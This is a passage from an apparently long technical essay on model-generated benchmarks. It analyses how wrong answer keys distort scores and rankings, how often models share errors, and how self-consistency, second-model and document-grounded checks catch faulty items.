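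That agreement is weak evidence that the two students' judgements are reliable, because they would have agreed about as often if each had failed about 4% of the scenarios at random. There were 13 failing judgements and 13 disagreements, so whenever one student failed a scenario, the other passed it.

Each student spent two hours on the task, or 45 seconds per scenario. That is enough time to notice an odd setting but hardly enough to check whether the role, the records and the tools fit together. Jia and colleagues also took the first ten scenarios in each category in the order left by the filter, not at random. If that order reflects the filter's scores, the sampled scenarios were better than the rest. Because the students did not rate any of the human-written scenarios, there is no way to know whether those would have scored higher than 4.31.

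## How wrong answer keys change model scores

When an item's key is wrong, a model loses the mark if it answers correctly and earns it if it makes the same mistake as the generator. The effect on a model's total score depends on how many keys are wrong and how often the model's answers match them.

### The score formula

Let e be the wrong-key rate, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and m the chance that it gives the false keyed answer on an item with a wrong key. The sound items make up a share 1 − e of the benchmark, and the model earns marks on a fraction a of them. The other items make up a share e, and it earns marks on a fraction m of those. Its expected score is therefore

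S = (1 − e)a + em.

A perfect model answers every question correctly (a = 1) and never matches a wrong key (m = 0), so it scores 1 − e. If 10% of the keys are wrong, it scores 90%, and a team that sees this score may look for a weakness the model doesn't have. A model that scores above 90% must be matching some of the wrong keys.

Suppose models A and B are equally likely to repeat a false keyed answer. The terms in m then cancel:

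S_A − S_B = (1 − e)(a_A − a_B).

Wrong keys that affect all models alike have little effect on a ranking. The better model stays ahead, but a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 9 when e = 0.10.

The order can change when m differs. If A is the better model, B overtakes it when

e(m_B − m_A) > (1 − e)(a_A − a_B).

Suppose e = 0.10. Model A gets 98% of the sound items right and repeats 5% of the false answers. Model B gets 90% of the sound items right but repeats 90% of the false answers, because it shares the generator's mistakes.

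| Model | Marks from sound items | Marks from items with a wrong key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2% | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% | 88.7% |
| B | 0.90 × 0.90 = 81.0% | 0.10 × 0.90 = 9.0% | 90.0% |

Model B comes out ahead although it is 8 points worse on the sound items. Since m cannot differ by more than 1 between two models, wrong keys cannot reverse their order if their true gap exceeds e/(1 − e), which is 11.1 points at e = 0.10, 5.3 points at 0.05 and 2.0 points at 0.02. Rankings among models with similar scores are therefore most at risk.

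A change in model rankings does not prove that the answer keys are wrong. In the test by Gill and colleagues, the order of models on CondaQA changed even though people had supplied the keys.

### How often models share a wrong answer

The chance that a model's answer matches the key on an item with a wrong key is m = (1 − c)r, where c is the model's chance of giving the true answer and r is the chance that a wrong answer matches the key.

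*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, which is a good guide to r. It used responses from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

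Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. A builder who tests only models from other companies therefore can't assume that their errors are independent of the generator's.

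Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key and rescored the other models against it. This resembles a benchmark with unchecked keys, except that people had written the questions. The errors in the key raised the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied it, especially models from the same company. More accurate models lost marks because they got no credit for correct answers to questions the first model had got wrong.

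### Whether models do better on their own items

The generator is the model most likely to repeat its own mistakes, which gives it an advantage when the answer key contains them. *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this advantage. Six models each generated test data based on six existing datasets, for tasks such as finding names in a text. To adjust for difficulty, the researchers subtracted the six models' average score on each dataset from each model's score on it. A model's "bias factor" is its adjusted score on its own data minus its average adjusted score on the other models' data, so a positive value means it did relatively better on its own data.

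They concluded that smaller models favour their own data and larger ones do not, but their results hardly support this. The average bias factor was higher for the smaller Mixtral model (0.061) than for the larger one (0.016), but lower for GPT-4o-mini (0.019) than for the larger GPT-4o (0.033). It was also lower for the smaller Llama model (−0.038) than for the larger one (−0.016). The larger Llama model's average is given as −0.095, which would fit the conclusion, but that figure is the sum of its six values. Most of the smaller Mixtral model's high average comes from a single dataset of tweets.

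Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, give a more detailed account, starting with a short proof. Suppose a model answers a question with probabilities p(y) over the possible answers y. If it writes the key and later answers the question afresh, the two match with probability

Σ p(y)².

For example, a model that answers "Seine" 80% of the time and "Loire" 20% of the time matches its own key 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model with the reverse percentages matches that key only 32% of the time. On average, the models in any group match their own keys at least as often as they match keys drawn from the whole group, because the difference between the two rates is a sum of squares. An individual model that is unsure of its answer may still match a confident model's keys more often than its own.

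Yuan and colleagues had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding. On each test, they divided the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group. This ratio was higher on the model's own test than on a human-made one, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. So a model that matched the group's average on the human-made mathematics test would score about 10% above the group's average on the test it wrote.

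Three further experiments looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time.

| What the model supplied | Increase, mathematics | Increase, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The questions, with another model's wording and answers | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The answer key to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The model's own answer key had the largest effect, accounting for 67% of the sum of the three increases in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These shares are approximate because the effects overlap, and in mathematics the three increases add up to 0.137, more than the overall increase of 0.103. The last experiment may also exaggerate the effect of wrong keys, because a generator can avoid questions that are hard for it, but here it had to answer questions that people had chosen. In the generated mathematics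 tests, o3-mini marked an average of 87.7% of the keys as correct, so e was about 12% if o3-mini was right.

Later studies usually find that models from the question generator's family have a smaller advantage, or none, when the answer keys have outside support. In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), the answers come from structured data about invented patients, and a language model writes only the patients' records. When GPT 5.3 rewrote records that a Kimi model had written, the ranking of the models under test stayed essentially the same. *DevBench* (2026) compared coding questions from three generators after validation and human review, and found no significant advantage for the generator's family. Model rankings on the three sets had correlations of at least 0.91.

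Zheng and colleagues removed questions that their filters flagged as faulty, including those with apparently wrong answer keys. On the remaining computer science questions in English, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on questions from their own family than on others, while the Claude model scored 9.1 points lower on questions from its own family. A model may score lower on its own family's questions simply because that family writes harder ones.

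An average can also hide large differences between models. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents that use online tools, reports that models scored an average of only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own family. But the model GLM-5.1 succeeded on 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others. Without this advantage, it would have been level with the third-placed model instead of clearly ahead. Two other models did about 19 points worse on their own family's tasks.

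Simply comparing the generators' families with other models can also mislead. In *MultivationBench* (2026), models from the generators' families scored 5.9 points higher overall, but their lead was no larger on the model-written tasks, so they were probably just stronger models.

Removing wrong keys may not remove every advantage a model has on questions it wrote. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three leading models write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate them into English and judge the translations. There was no answer key, but each model ranked its own translations first on average. This was partly because the models judged themselves, which cannot happen under exact match. Some advantage remained even when an independent program did the scoring, apparently because each model's repetitive style made its own texts easier for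 it to translate. This effect should be weaker for short questions in widely used languages.

The results fit the formula. If e is close to zero, a model gains almost nothing from a high m. The studies differ too much in their tasks and models to prove that checking the keys caused the difference in results, but a builder who hasn't checked the keys has good reason to leave models related to the generator out of the comparison, as Koc did.

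### Smoke tests with a few wrong keys

The formula supports the case for rerunning a fixed pack every night. Because e stays the same, the score changes by

change in S = (1 − e) × (change in a) + e × (change in m).

Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong and a working system has a = 0.95 and m = 0.30, so it scores 88.5%. If someone then breaks the prompt template and a falls to 0.20 and m to 0.05, the score falls to 18.5%, an obvious drop.

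With a fixed pass mark, a few wrong keys can cause a model that answers every question correctly to fail. Suppose a team applies Koc's 95% threshold to a generated pack of 40 questions, so a model must match 38 keys to pass. If three keys are wrong, a perfect model matches 37, or 92.5%, and fails.

If each item's answer key has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 32% of 40-item packs will contain at least three wrong keys. That share rises to 78% if the chance is 10% and falls to about 5% if it is 2%.

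A model's score can also fall when its answers become more accurate. Suppose the current version gets 36 of the 37 sound items right and gives the false answer in the key on two of the other three, so it passes with 38 out of 40. The next version does equally well on the sound items but answers those two questions correctly. It scores 36, or 90%, and the test blocks the release. A list of the items whose results changed would let a developer spot this in minutes, because the two answers newly marked wrong are true.

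Generating a new pack for each run, as Koc also proposes, removes the fixed baseline. Each night's pack has different wrong keys and may also be easier or harder than the last. With a wrong-key rate of 5%, a perfect model would score 100% on about 13% of new 40-item packs and 92.5% or less on about 32%, so it would miss a 95% pass mark roughly one night in three. The team could get its baseline back by also running the last working version on the new pack, which adds only 40 short questions per run.

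### Sampling error on 40 to 50 items

Even with perfect keys, a small pack gives only a rough estimate of how a model would do on all the questions that the builder might have asked. For n independently chosen items, the standard error of the score is

√(S(1 − S)/n),

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. The table gives this margin in percentage points.

| Expected score | 40 items | 50 items | 400 items |
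|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | ±6.8 | ±6.0 | ±2.1 |
| 90% | ±9.3 | ±8.3 | ±2.9 |
| 50% | ±15.5 | ±13.9 | ±4.9 |

The approximation is poor near 100%, since no score can go higher, but it shows the size of the problem. If a team compares scores on two different 40-item packs, the margin at a score of 90% grows by a factor of √2 to about 13 points. An unchanged system could easily score 92.5% one night and 82.5% the next.

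On a single small pack, chance often affects a score more than wrong keys do. The reverse is true of a larger pack, because adding items reduces the margin of error but doesn't correct the keys. With 4,000 items, the margin of error for a score of 90% is only 0.9 points, while a wrong-key rate of 5% still lowers a perfect model's score by 5 points.

These margins apply when the pack stands in for a wider set of questions. They overstate the uncertainty when a team compares two versions of a system on the same items, because both versions face the same easy and hard questions. In that case, the items on which the results differ are the useful evidence. Suppose the results differ on five items and the new version does worse on all five. If the versions were equally good and each difference were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, this would happen once in 32 times (0.5⁵), so the team has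 reason to investigate.

### GSM8K before and after revision

Flawed items can also distort rankings on well-known benchmarks. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues examined GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written by people. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom among the models compared to second after the benchmark was revised.

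The paper gives the share of invalid questions as about 5%, but reviewers had labelled 88 of the 997 questions in its own experiment invalid (8.8%). Those labels come from GSM8K-Platinum, a rechecked version of the test. A summary by the Stanford AI Lab repeats both the 5% and the 88.

The formula helps to explain how so few items could move a model so far. Dropping all the flawed items changes a model's score from S to a, and

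a − S = e(a − m),

which cannot be more than e. If the revision dropped those 88 questions, no model could have gained more than 8.8 points. The models compared must therefore have had similar scores, as strong models usually do on a school test.

Grading faults were probably another cause. When Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 questions, they found about 30 invalid, of which about 28 had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. On a problem about popsicles and ice cream bars, for example, the scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A strong model can lose many marks this way without making a mathematical mistake.

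### Finding suspect items from response patterns

Model responses can help a benchmark builder find faulty items. Models with high overall scores should answer a sound item correctly more often than models with low scores. A wrong key tends to reverse this pattern, because strong models lose the mark when they give the true answer, while some weak models gain it by giving the false answer in the key.

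The invented results below illustrate this. A 1 means the response matched the key, and the last row gives the correlation between each column and the models' scores on the other items.

| Model | Score on other items | Capital of Australia, keyed "Canberra" | Longest river in France, keyed "Seine" | A wrong key that all the models share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
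| C | 80% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with score | | +0.72 | −0.94 | Undefined |

Truong and colleagues base their method on the same idea. They assume that a model's total score captures everything the test measures about its ability. The formula from the Polish school study then applies, with models in place of pupils and the same discrimination for every item. Under this assumption, no two items should correlate negatively, and every item should correlate positively with the total score. For each item, the researchers calculate two statistics that measure how well it agrees with the other items and one that measures how well it agrees with the total. An expert then reviews the items with the lowest values first.

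They tried this on nine benchmarks, using responses from between 40 and 91 models. For each benchmark, experts read the 50 most suspicious questions. In the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults, and the share was lower in the others. A random sample of 50 questions from a benchmark with 9% faulty items would contain four or five faulty ones on average.

The Thai expert described a fault that few casual readers would notice. A question asked how many nouns a passage contained. The answer was seven, but no option gave that number, probably because scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking numeral for three.

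The flags need human review because a valid question can also have a negative correlation. If most of a test is arithmetic and one question is about poetry, the models that are best at arithmetic may do worse on it. The method also misses faults. No single statistic flagged all the invalid questions in GSM8K, and each flagged a somewhat different set.

A language model can make a first pass through the items. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions with their keys and sample responses, and 98% of the questions it marked invalid were invalid. But almost all of these had grading faults, which a judge can recognise by noticing that "$7.00" and "$7" mean the same thing, so the result is only weak evidence that o1 could find false answers to obscure questions.

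Response patterns are least likely to reveal a wrong key when the models share the generator's error. In the last column of the table, every model gives the same false answer, so scores on the item don't vary and it looks like an easy question that every model got right. The problem is worse if strong models repeat the error more often than weak ones, because the correlation is then positive and the item looks sound. This is a realistic worry, since Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tended to agree on their mistakes.

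More varied models reduce the problem. Truong and colleagues found that the flags became more precise as they added models, organisations and newer releases, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Smaller groups give noisier results. Zheng and colleagues, who mostly used ten models, found negative correlations for 7.0% to 12.3% of items, depending on the generator. Two people who read about 150 of the items marked only 3.4% as fatally flawed. Generators with more negative correlations also tended to have more fatal flaws, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

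Koc tested eight models from four related families, far too few to identify a bad item with confidence using this method. For a pack of 40 short questions, looking up every answer would take less work than collecting responses from 60 models.

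## Self-consistency tests

The self-consistency test needs fewer resources than the other check that Koc's script leaves out. A builder can run it before any other model takes the benchmark, without a reference work or an expert. Getting one extra answer to each question in a pack of 40 takes 40 short model calls.

### Five versions of the test

| Test | What happens | Extra calls per item | What it catches best |
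|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer | The generator answers its own question in a new conversation | 1 | Slips that the generator makes only some of the time |
| Majority answer | The generator answers many times, and a program compares the commonest answer with the key | Often 10 to 50 | The same slips, more reliably |
| Round trip | A model writes a question for a given answer, then answers that question in a new conversation | 1 | Vague questions, and questions that fit a different answer |
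| Second model | A different model answers the question | 1 or more | Mistakes peculiar to the generator |
| Option scoring | A model rates the correctness of each option separately | Up to 1 per option | Items with several correct options or none |

The new conversation matters because a model that can still see "Sydney" in its earlier reply is likely to repeat it.

In a round trip, the builder might start from "Canberra" and ask for a question with that answer. If the model writes "Name a city in Australia", it may well answer "Melbourne" when it sees the question again, and the mismatch shows that the question is too vague. *Reverse Question Answering* (2024) tested models on writing a question for a given answer. Its final prompt requires a question with only one possible answer and lets the model reply "IDK" if no such question exists. Models were much worse at writing questions for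 numerical answers than at answering such questions. They also often answered their own faulty questions correctly. A round trip can detect these faults because the model's answer differs from the one it was given.

A second model can be more useful than more answers from the generator. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), two large models flagged a small Qwen model's errors better than 100 of its own answers did. However, the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data.

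Option scoring addresses questions with more than one correct answer, which the other tests tend to miss. Suppose a question asks which of 4, 7, 9 and 11 is prime, and the key is 7. If a model has to choose one option, it may choose 7, and the question passes. If it rates each option separately, it should give 7 and 11 equally high marks. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, used this test on 400 generated questions and kept a question only if the keyed option led every other option by at least 2 points out of 10.

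### How many wrong keys get through

A checker's value depends mainly on how often it confirms wrong answer keys. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items, 100 of them with wrong keys, and the builder keeps only items whose keys the checker confirms. The table compares two checkers that each confirm 95% of the correct keys. The first makes different mistakes from the generator and confirms 5% of the wrong keys, while the second shares many of the generator's mistakes and confirms 60%.

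| | Checker with its own mistakes | Checker that shares the generator's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| True keys confirmed, out of 900 | 855 | 855 |
| False keys confirmed, out of 100 | 5 | 60 |
| Items accepted | 860 | 915 |
| Wrong-key rate among accepted items | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| Items rejected | 140 | 85 |
| Rejected items whose key was true | 45 (32%) | 45 (53%) |

In general, if t is the share of true keys that the checker confirms and f the share of false ones, the wrong-key rate falls from e to

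e′ = ef / (ef + (1 − e)t).

The worse checker agrees with the generator more often, on 91.5% of items compared with 86% for the better one. A builder who took higher agreement as a sign of quality would therefore choose the worse checker.

The rate f is the same quantity as m in the formula for model scores, so it depends on how often the checker's wrong answers match the key. Suppose they match 60% of the time, the average that Kim and colleagues found between pairs of models on one leaderboard. A checker that answers half of the affected questions correctly would confirm 30% of the wrong keys, and 3.4% of the accepted items would have a wrong key.

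### When a model agrees with its own mistake

Asking the generator the same question many times helps only if its most common answer is right. Suppose a model answers "Loire" 80% of the time and "Seine" 20% of the time when asked for the longest river in France. It will sometimes write "Seine" as the key, but the majority of 25 fresh answers will nearly always be "Loire", so the test catches the error. If the percentages are reversed, the majority will nearly always be "Seine", and collecting more answers makes that even more likely. The test then confirms the wrong key and rejects the item when the generator wrote "Loire".

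*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often models' consistent answers to hard questions are wrong. In a graduate computing course, 53 students collected 265,000 answers from models in the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers per question in each run. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and from a mathematics competition. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of runs, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those runs.

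Ding's figures also give a rough value for f. GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong in 52% of the science runs, so about 71% of its wrong majority answers had at least 80% agreement (0.77 × 0.48 / 0.52). A single fresh answer would therefore repeat a wrong majority answer at least 57% of the time (0.71 × 0.8). This makes the 60% in the table above realistic for a generator that checks its own work on hard questions. It is probably too pessimistic for easy questions, where a capable model has few firm misconceptions. Ding also notes that some of the GPQA keys may be wrong, which would make the model look worse than it is.

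Newer models can also give wrong answers consistently. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 of the science questions ten times each. It reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those.

Two inexpensive changes make the test stricter. The first is to have the model reason step by step before it answers, which cut the share of wrong answers among GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. The second is to shuffle the options between attempts, because a model that repeatedly answers "B" may be favouring the position. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content for only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%.

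### Consistent items that people reject

*From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (Roemmele and Gordon, 2024), an early study of 11 open models, compared self-consistency with human judgement. The models wrote items in the style of COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect. In one original COPA item, a girl receives a trophy, and the model must choose the more likely cause, that she won a spelling bee or that she made a new friend.

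Each model made 1,000 attempts to write an item and then answered the items it had produced, with the two alternatives in random order. The format check also removed copies of existing items. People judged 300 items per model. An item was valid only if an expert and two outside raters all found the keyed alternative more plausible. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Passed the format check | Model's answer matched its own key | Valid according to people |
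|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7B | 98.3% | 51.2% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.3% | 77.7% | 31.0% |
| Phi-2 | 98.7% | 82.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.8% | 85.8% | 46.3% |

Models that agreed with their own answer keys more often generally wrote more valid items, so self-consistency could distinguish the worst generator from the best, which the format check could not. But it was a poor guide to whether an individual item was valid. Llama 2 70B confirmed 85.8% of its items, but only 46.3% of its items were valid. Even if it confirmed every valid item, about 46% of the items it confirmed were invalid ((85.8 − 46.3) / 85.8).

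Guessing explains some of the gap, because a model that chooses at random between two answers confirms half of its keys on average. Many invalid items also had no clear answer. In one, somebody opens an envelope and finds either $1,000 or nothing. Either could happen. Today's models would do much better on both measures, but a model can still choose the same answer every time to a badly made item like this one.

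### Errors that different models share

Choosing a checker from another company adds only a little independence. In Kim and colleagues' data, after adjustment for accuracy, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs on one leaderboard and 6.6 points more often on the other.

Studies from 2026 also find that models from different companies share many errors. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, Ding found that they chose the same wrong option between 50% and 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model. Based on each model's separate habits, they would be expected to match only 27% to 38% of the time. Each comparison uses only 12 to 15 questions, and the result for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

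*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even larger overlap. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. Adding more checkers and taking a vote can therefore be less accurate than using the best checker alone.

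*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems on which four models gave the same answer but disagreed with the key. Two of the answers were correct but in a different format. On the other four problems, the models made the same error for the same reason. On a chemistry problem, for instance, they all gave the energy per mole when the key gave it per gram. If one of these models had written the key, the other three would have confirmed the error.

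Some of the overlap in models' errors on multiple-choice tests comes from shared habits rather than shared beliefs. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* examined which questions different models failed together. The largest part of the pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and little of it remained after the researchers rotated the options. They recommend counting a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every rotation. Short-answer items like Koc's avoid this problem because they have no answer letters.

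Benchmark builders might find a more independent checker by looking beyond the leading models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models as judges choosing the better of two responses. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was 0.07. But the open-weight judges were less accurate, and a weaker checker rejects more correct answer keys. The study found that a more independent panel did not always give the most accurate vote.

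Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest a way to measure how alike two models are before using one to check the other. They collected replies from 38 models to open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' replies together, after correcting for the mix of characters in each. Texts that share many patterns compress well together. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks and scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, with 0 as the level expected by chance. The score averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. When they compared the replies by meaning instead, the two averages were nearly the same (0.141 and 0.139).

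Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou leave open whether choosing models this way would improve a group's accuracy, so it might not give a builder an answer key with fewer errors.

### Benchmarks that use these checks

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* describes BenchMaker, a method that relies mostly on the generator to check its own output. The model checks each part of a question as it writes and starts again if it finds an error. It then answers the question several times. If the most common answer differs from the answer key, the model compares the reasoning behind the two answers and selects which to keep, so a conflict can lead to a corrected key instead of a discarded question.

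The researchers had o3-mini judge the answer keys on a scale where an established human-made mathematics set scores 1. With GPT-4o mini as the generator, checking each part raised the mathematics score from 0.660 to 0.928, and settling conflicts raised it to 0.987. Together, the two steps increased the cost per item from $0.003 to $0.004. Asking the model to review and revise a finished item had brought only small gains in mathematics and almost none in language understanding.

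The score of 0.987 may be too generous, since both models come from OpenAI and could share errors. Later steps that made the questions harder lowered it to 0.922. People found six faulty items among 80, three with wrong answer keys and three with confusing questions. All six had passed the generator's own checks. A model judge flagged five items, only three of which were among those six.

*How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) makes checking easier by dividing each item into small steps. Its framework, CHASE, covers questions about documents, programming tasks and mathematics. A mathematics item starts from an existing problem, for example one with the answer that Jack has 4 pens. GPT-4o mini adds a step in which Jill has three times as many, and gives the answer as 12. Two models from other companies, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama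 3.1 70B, must both get 12 before the process continues. The final problem may have up to eight such steps, but the checkers solve only one at a time. If they disagree with GPT-4o mini's answer, the cause is therefore more likely to be an error in that answer than the difficulty of the question.

Patel and colleagues read 100 items from each of the three benchmarks and found 7 errors in mathematics, 6 in the document questions and 3 in the programming tasks. When they asked a model directly for harder mathematics problems, 34 of 100 were faulty. The checks alone do not explain this difference, because CHASE also builds its problems differently. Patel and colleagues call their verification "soft" and expect some ambiguous questions and wrong answers to remain. Creating the 500 mathematics problems cost about $40, or 8 cents each, and would take 200 hours if the model calls ran one at a time.

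A check can also run without removing many questions. Besides scoring the options, Pathirage and Srijomkwan had GPT-5 mini rate how relevant each question was to the recent news fact behind it. A question needed at least 8 out of 10 to pass. Of the 200 questions in the finished benchmark, 190 scored 10, nine scored 9 and one scored 8. These scores cover only accepted questions, so they do not show how many the filter rejected, but Pathirage and Srijomkwan conclude that it "screens out little".

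Nobody reviewed the finished set by hand, and faults remained. Some questions referred to "the article" without naming it. One relied on a statement that a television series premiered on Sunday, 18 November 2025, but that date was a Tuesday. Another asked when a share price had reached its highest point of the past year, so its answer key was correct only on the day of publication. The filter measured only whether questions were relevant to their source, and all of these were.

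### Hard questions that fail the test

A checker can also disagree with a correct key because the question is hard. The 45 sound items lost in the calculation above would therefore be disproportionately hard. Suppose 800 of the 900 sound items are easy and 100 are hard, and the checker confirms 99% of the easy items and 63% of the hard ones. The overall rate is still 95%, but the builder loses 37 hard items and 8 easy ones. The remaining benchmark has fewer wrong keys but is less able to separate strong models.

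BenchMaker uses the same disagreement to measure difficulty, labeling each item with the share of the generator's answers that differ from the key. In mathematics, this raised the correlation between the labels and the error rates of 21 models from 0.20 to 0.42. Some of that correlation may come from faulty items, since a wrong key increases both the generator's disagreement and the other models' measured error rates.

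The pattern of disagreement can help distinguish the two cases. For finished mathematics items, Patel and colleagues propose having several models that had no part in writing the items answer them. The builder keeps an item if at least two models reach the keyed answer and the rest do not agree on a different one. If most models agree on another answer, the builder discards the item. If their answers are scattered and none matches the key, a person reads the item.

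This rule keeps some hard items that a single checker would reject, but it still rejects a correctly keyed item when most models share a misconception. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed 6 of the 46 science questions that Ding compared. On one of those questions, all four chose D where the key was B. Either the key or the models could be wrong, and asking the models again would not settle which.

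## Checking items against outside evidence

To settle a disagreement between an answer key and several models, a builder needs evidence from outside the models, such as a document, a database or the output of a program. The context field in Koc's packs does not count, because the generator wrote it too.

Some benchmark builders give the language model a document before it writes an item, and others search for evidence afterward. If the answer is a recorded fact or a number, a program can look it up or calculate it.

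### Writing from a document and matching the quotations

In document-grounded generation, the generator receives a passage and writes questions that the passage answers. *YourBench* (Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) presents a general tool for this. A program splits the user's documents into passages, and the generator receives one or more of them with a summary of the whole document. It returns each question with an answer and one or more citations, which are sentences copied from the passage to support the answer.

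A program then checks the copying. For each citation c, it finds the stretch of text s in the passage that resembles it most:

match(c) = max over s of 2 × LCS(c, s) / (|c| + |s|).

Here |c| and |s| are the lengths of the two texts, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both in the same order. A perfect copy scores 1. The program keeps an item if its citations average more than 0.85, and an item without citations scores 0.

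Matching citations against the source text removes invented quotations, but the program never compares the citation with the answer. One question about a news report asks how many children a woman had, and the keyed answer, four, is right. The citation accurately copies a sentence from the report, but that sentence describes her positive attitude and does not mention children. Similarly, a generator could support "Sydney" as the capital of Australia with a genuine sentence about Sydney being the country's largest city.

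The tolerance for small differences is another weakness. Suppose a document contains the sentence "Canberra has been the seat of the Australian parliament since 1927." If the generator copies it but writes "Sydney" for "Canberra", the citation still scores 0.95 and passes. A builder could require exact copies, but would then lose items over a changed comma.

To measure quality after filtering, Shashidhar and colleagues had 20 trained annotators judge 2,000 questions from many generators. Three annotators rated each question, which counted as valid if most of them found it clear, sensible and answerable from the supplied text alone. They also checked whether the citations supported the answer. On average, about 85% of questions were valid. The highest rate was 96%, for OpenAI's o3-mini, but its questions were the least varied.

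The other 15% includes items whose answers looked right, so it is not a wrong-key rate. Shashidhar and colleagues do not break it down by fault, but they print three invalid items. One is the question about the children. In another, about cybersecurity, the answer also looked right and only the citations were wrong. The third had a bad citation and an answer that overstated how a child's death had influenced a hearing on a daycare bill. Three examples can't show how common each fault is. The annotators also judged answers against the document, so they would not have counted an error in the document itself.

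### Comparing grounded items with human ones

In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) tested whether model-written questions give similar results to human-written ones. They took 100 samples from each of 12 datasets of human-written questions, mostly about short passages. Models wrote new questions about the same passages, and a range of models answered both sets. The model rankings from the two sets had a correlation of 0.91, and the accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.74.

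For most datasets, a model had reworded the human-written questions to make sense without the passage and had written the wrong options, which may have made the human and generated sets more alike. Llama 4 Maverick, itself one of the generators, judged whether the generated answers were correct by reading each passage and scoring the answer from 1 to 10. All but the smaller generators averaged above 9.5, but Majurski and Matuszek report only spot checks by people.

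Shashidhar and colleagues made a similar comparison with seven subjects from MMLU, using Wikipedia pages as source documents. Eight models ranked in the same order on the generated questions as on the originals. However, that order is fragile, because the second, third and fourth models' averages of the published subject scores are within 0.6 points of one another on the generated questions, compared with 5.8 points on the originals.

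Seven of the eight models scored between 80% and 92% on the original social science questions but between 46% and 52% on the generated ones. Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that the generated questions are harder. Wrong answer keys or questions with several correct options would also lower strong models to similar scores, so someone would have to read the questions to find out why the scores fell.

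### Starting from sentences that already have a source

*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) starts from Wikipedia sentences that carry a footnote. A program splits each sentence into separate claims, and a model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. The program downloads each cited page, and a model judges whether the page supports the claim. If no cited page does, *IRB* drops the claim. Many claims fail for technical reasons, such as a dead link or evidence in a video.

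This check compares meanings, so it should reject an accurate but irrelevant quotation. A model then turns the claim into a small graph of names and relations, and a program hides one name, which becomes the keyed answer. A model writes a question from the rest of the graph, and another model call checks whether the question has only one answer.

Two students then checked each of 200 randomly chosen items, separately at first and then together if they disagreed. They judged, in order, whether the question was well-formed, whether answering it required every part of the underlying fact, and whether the answer was correct and unique. 189 items (94.5%) passed. Ten had malformed questions, none contained an unnecessary fact, and one had more than one possible answer.

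Because the students applied the criteria in order, they may have counted a malformed question with a bad answer only as malformed. The share of bad answers in the sample was therefore between 0.5% and 5.5%. It would be 5.5% if all ten malformed questions also had bad answers.

### Searching after the item is written

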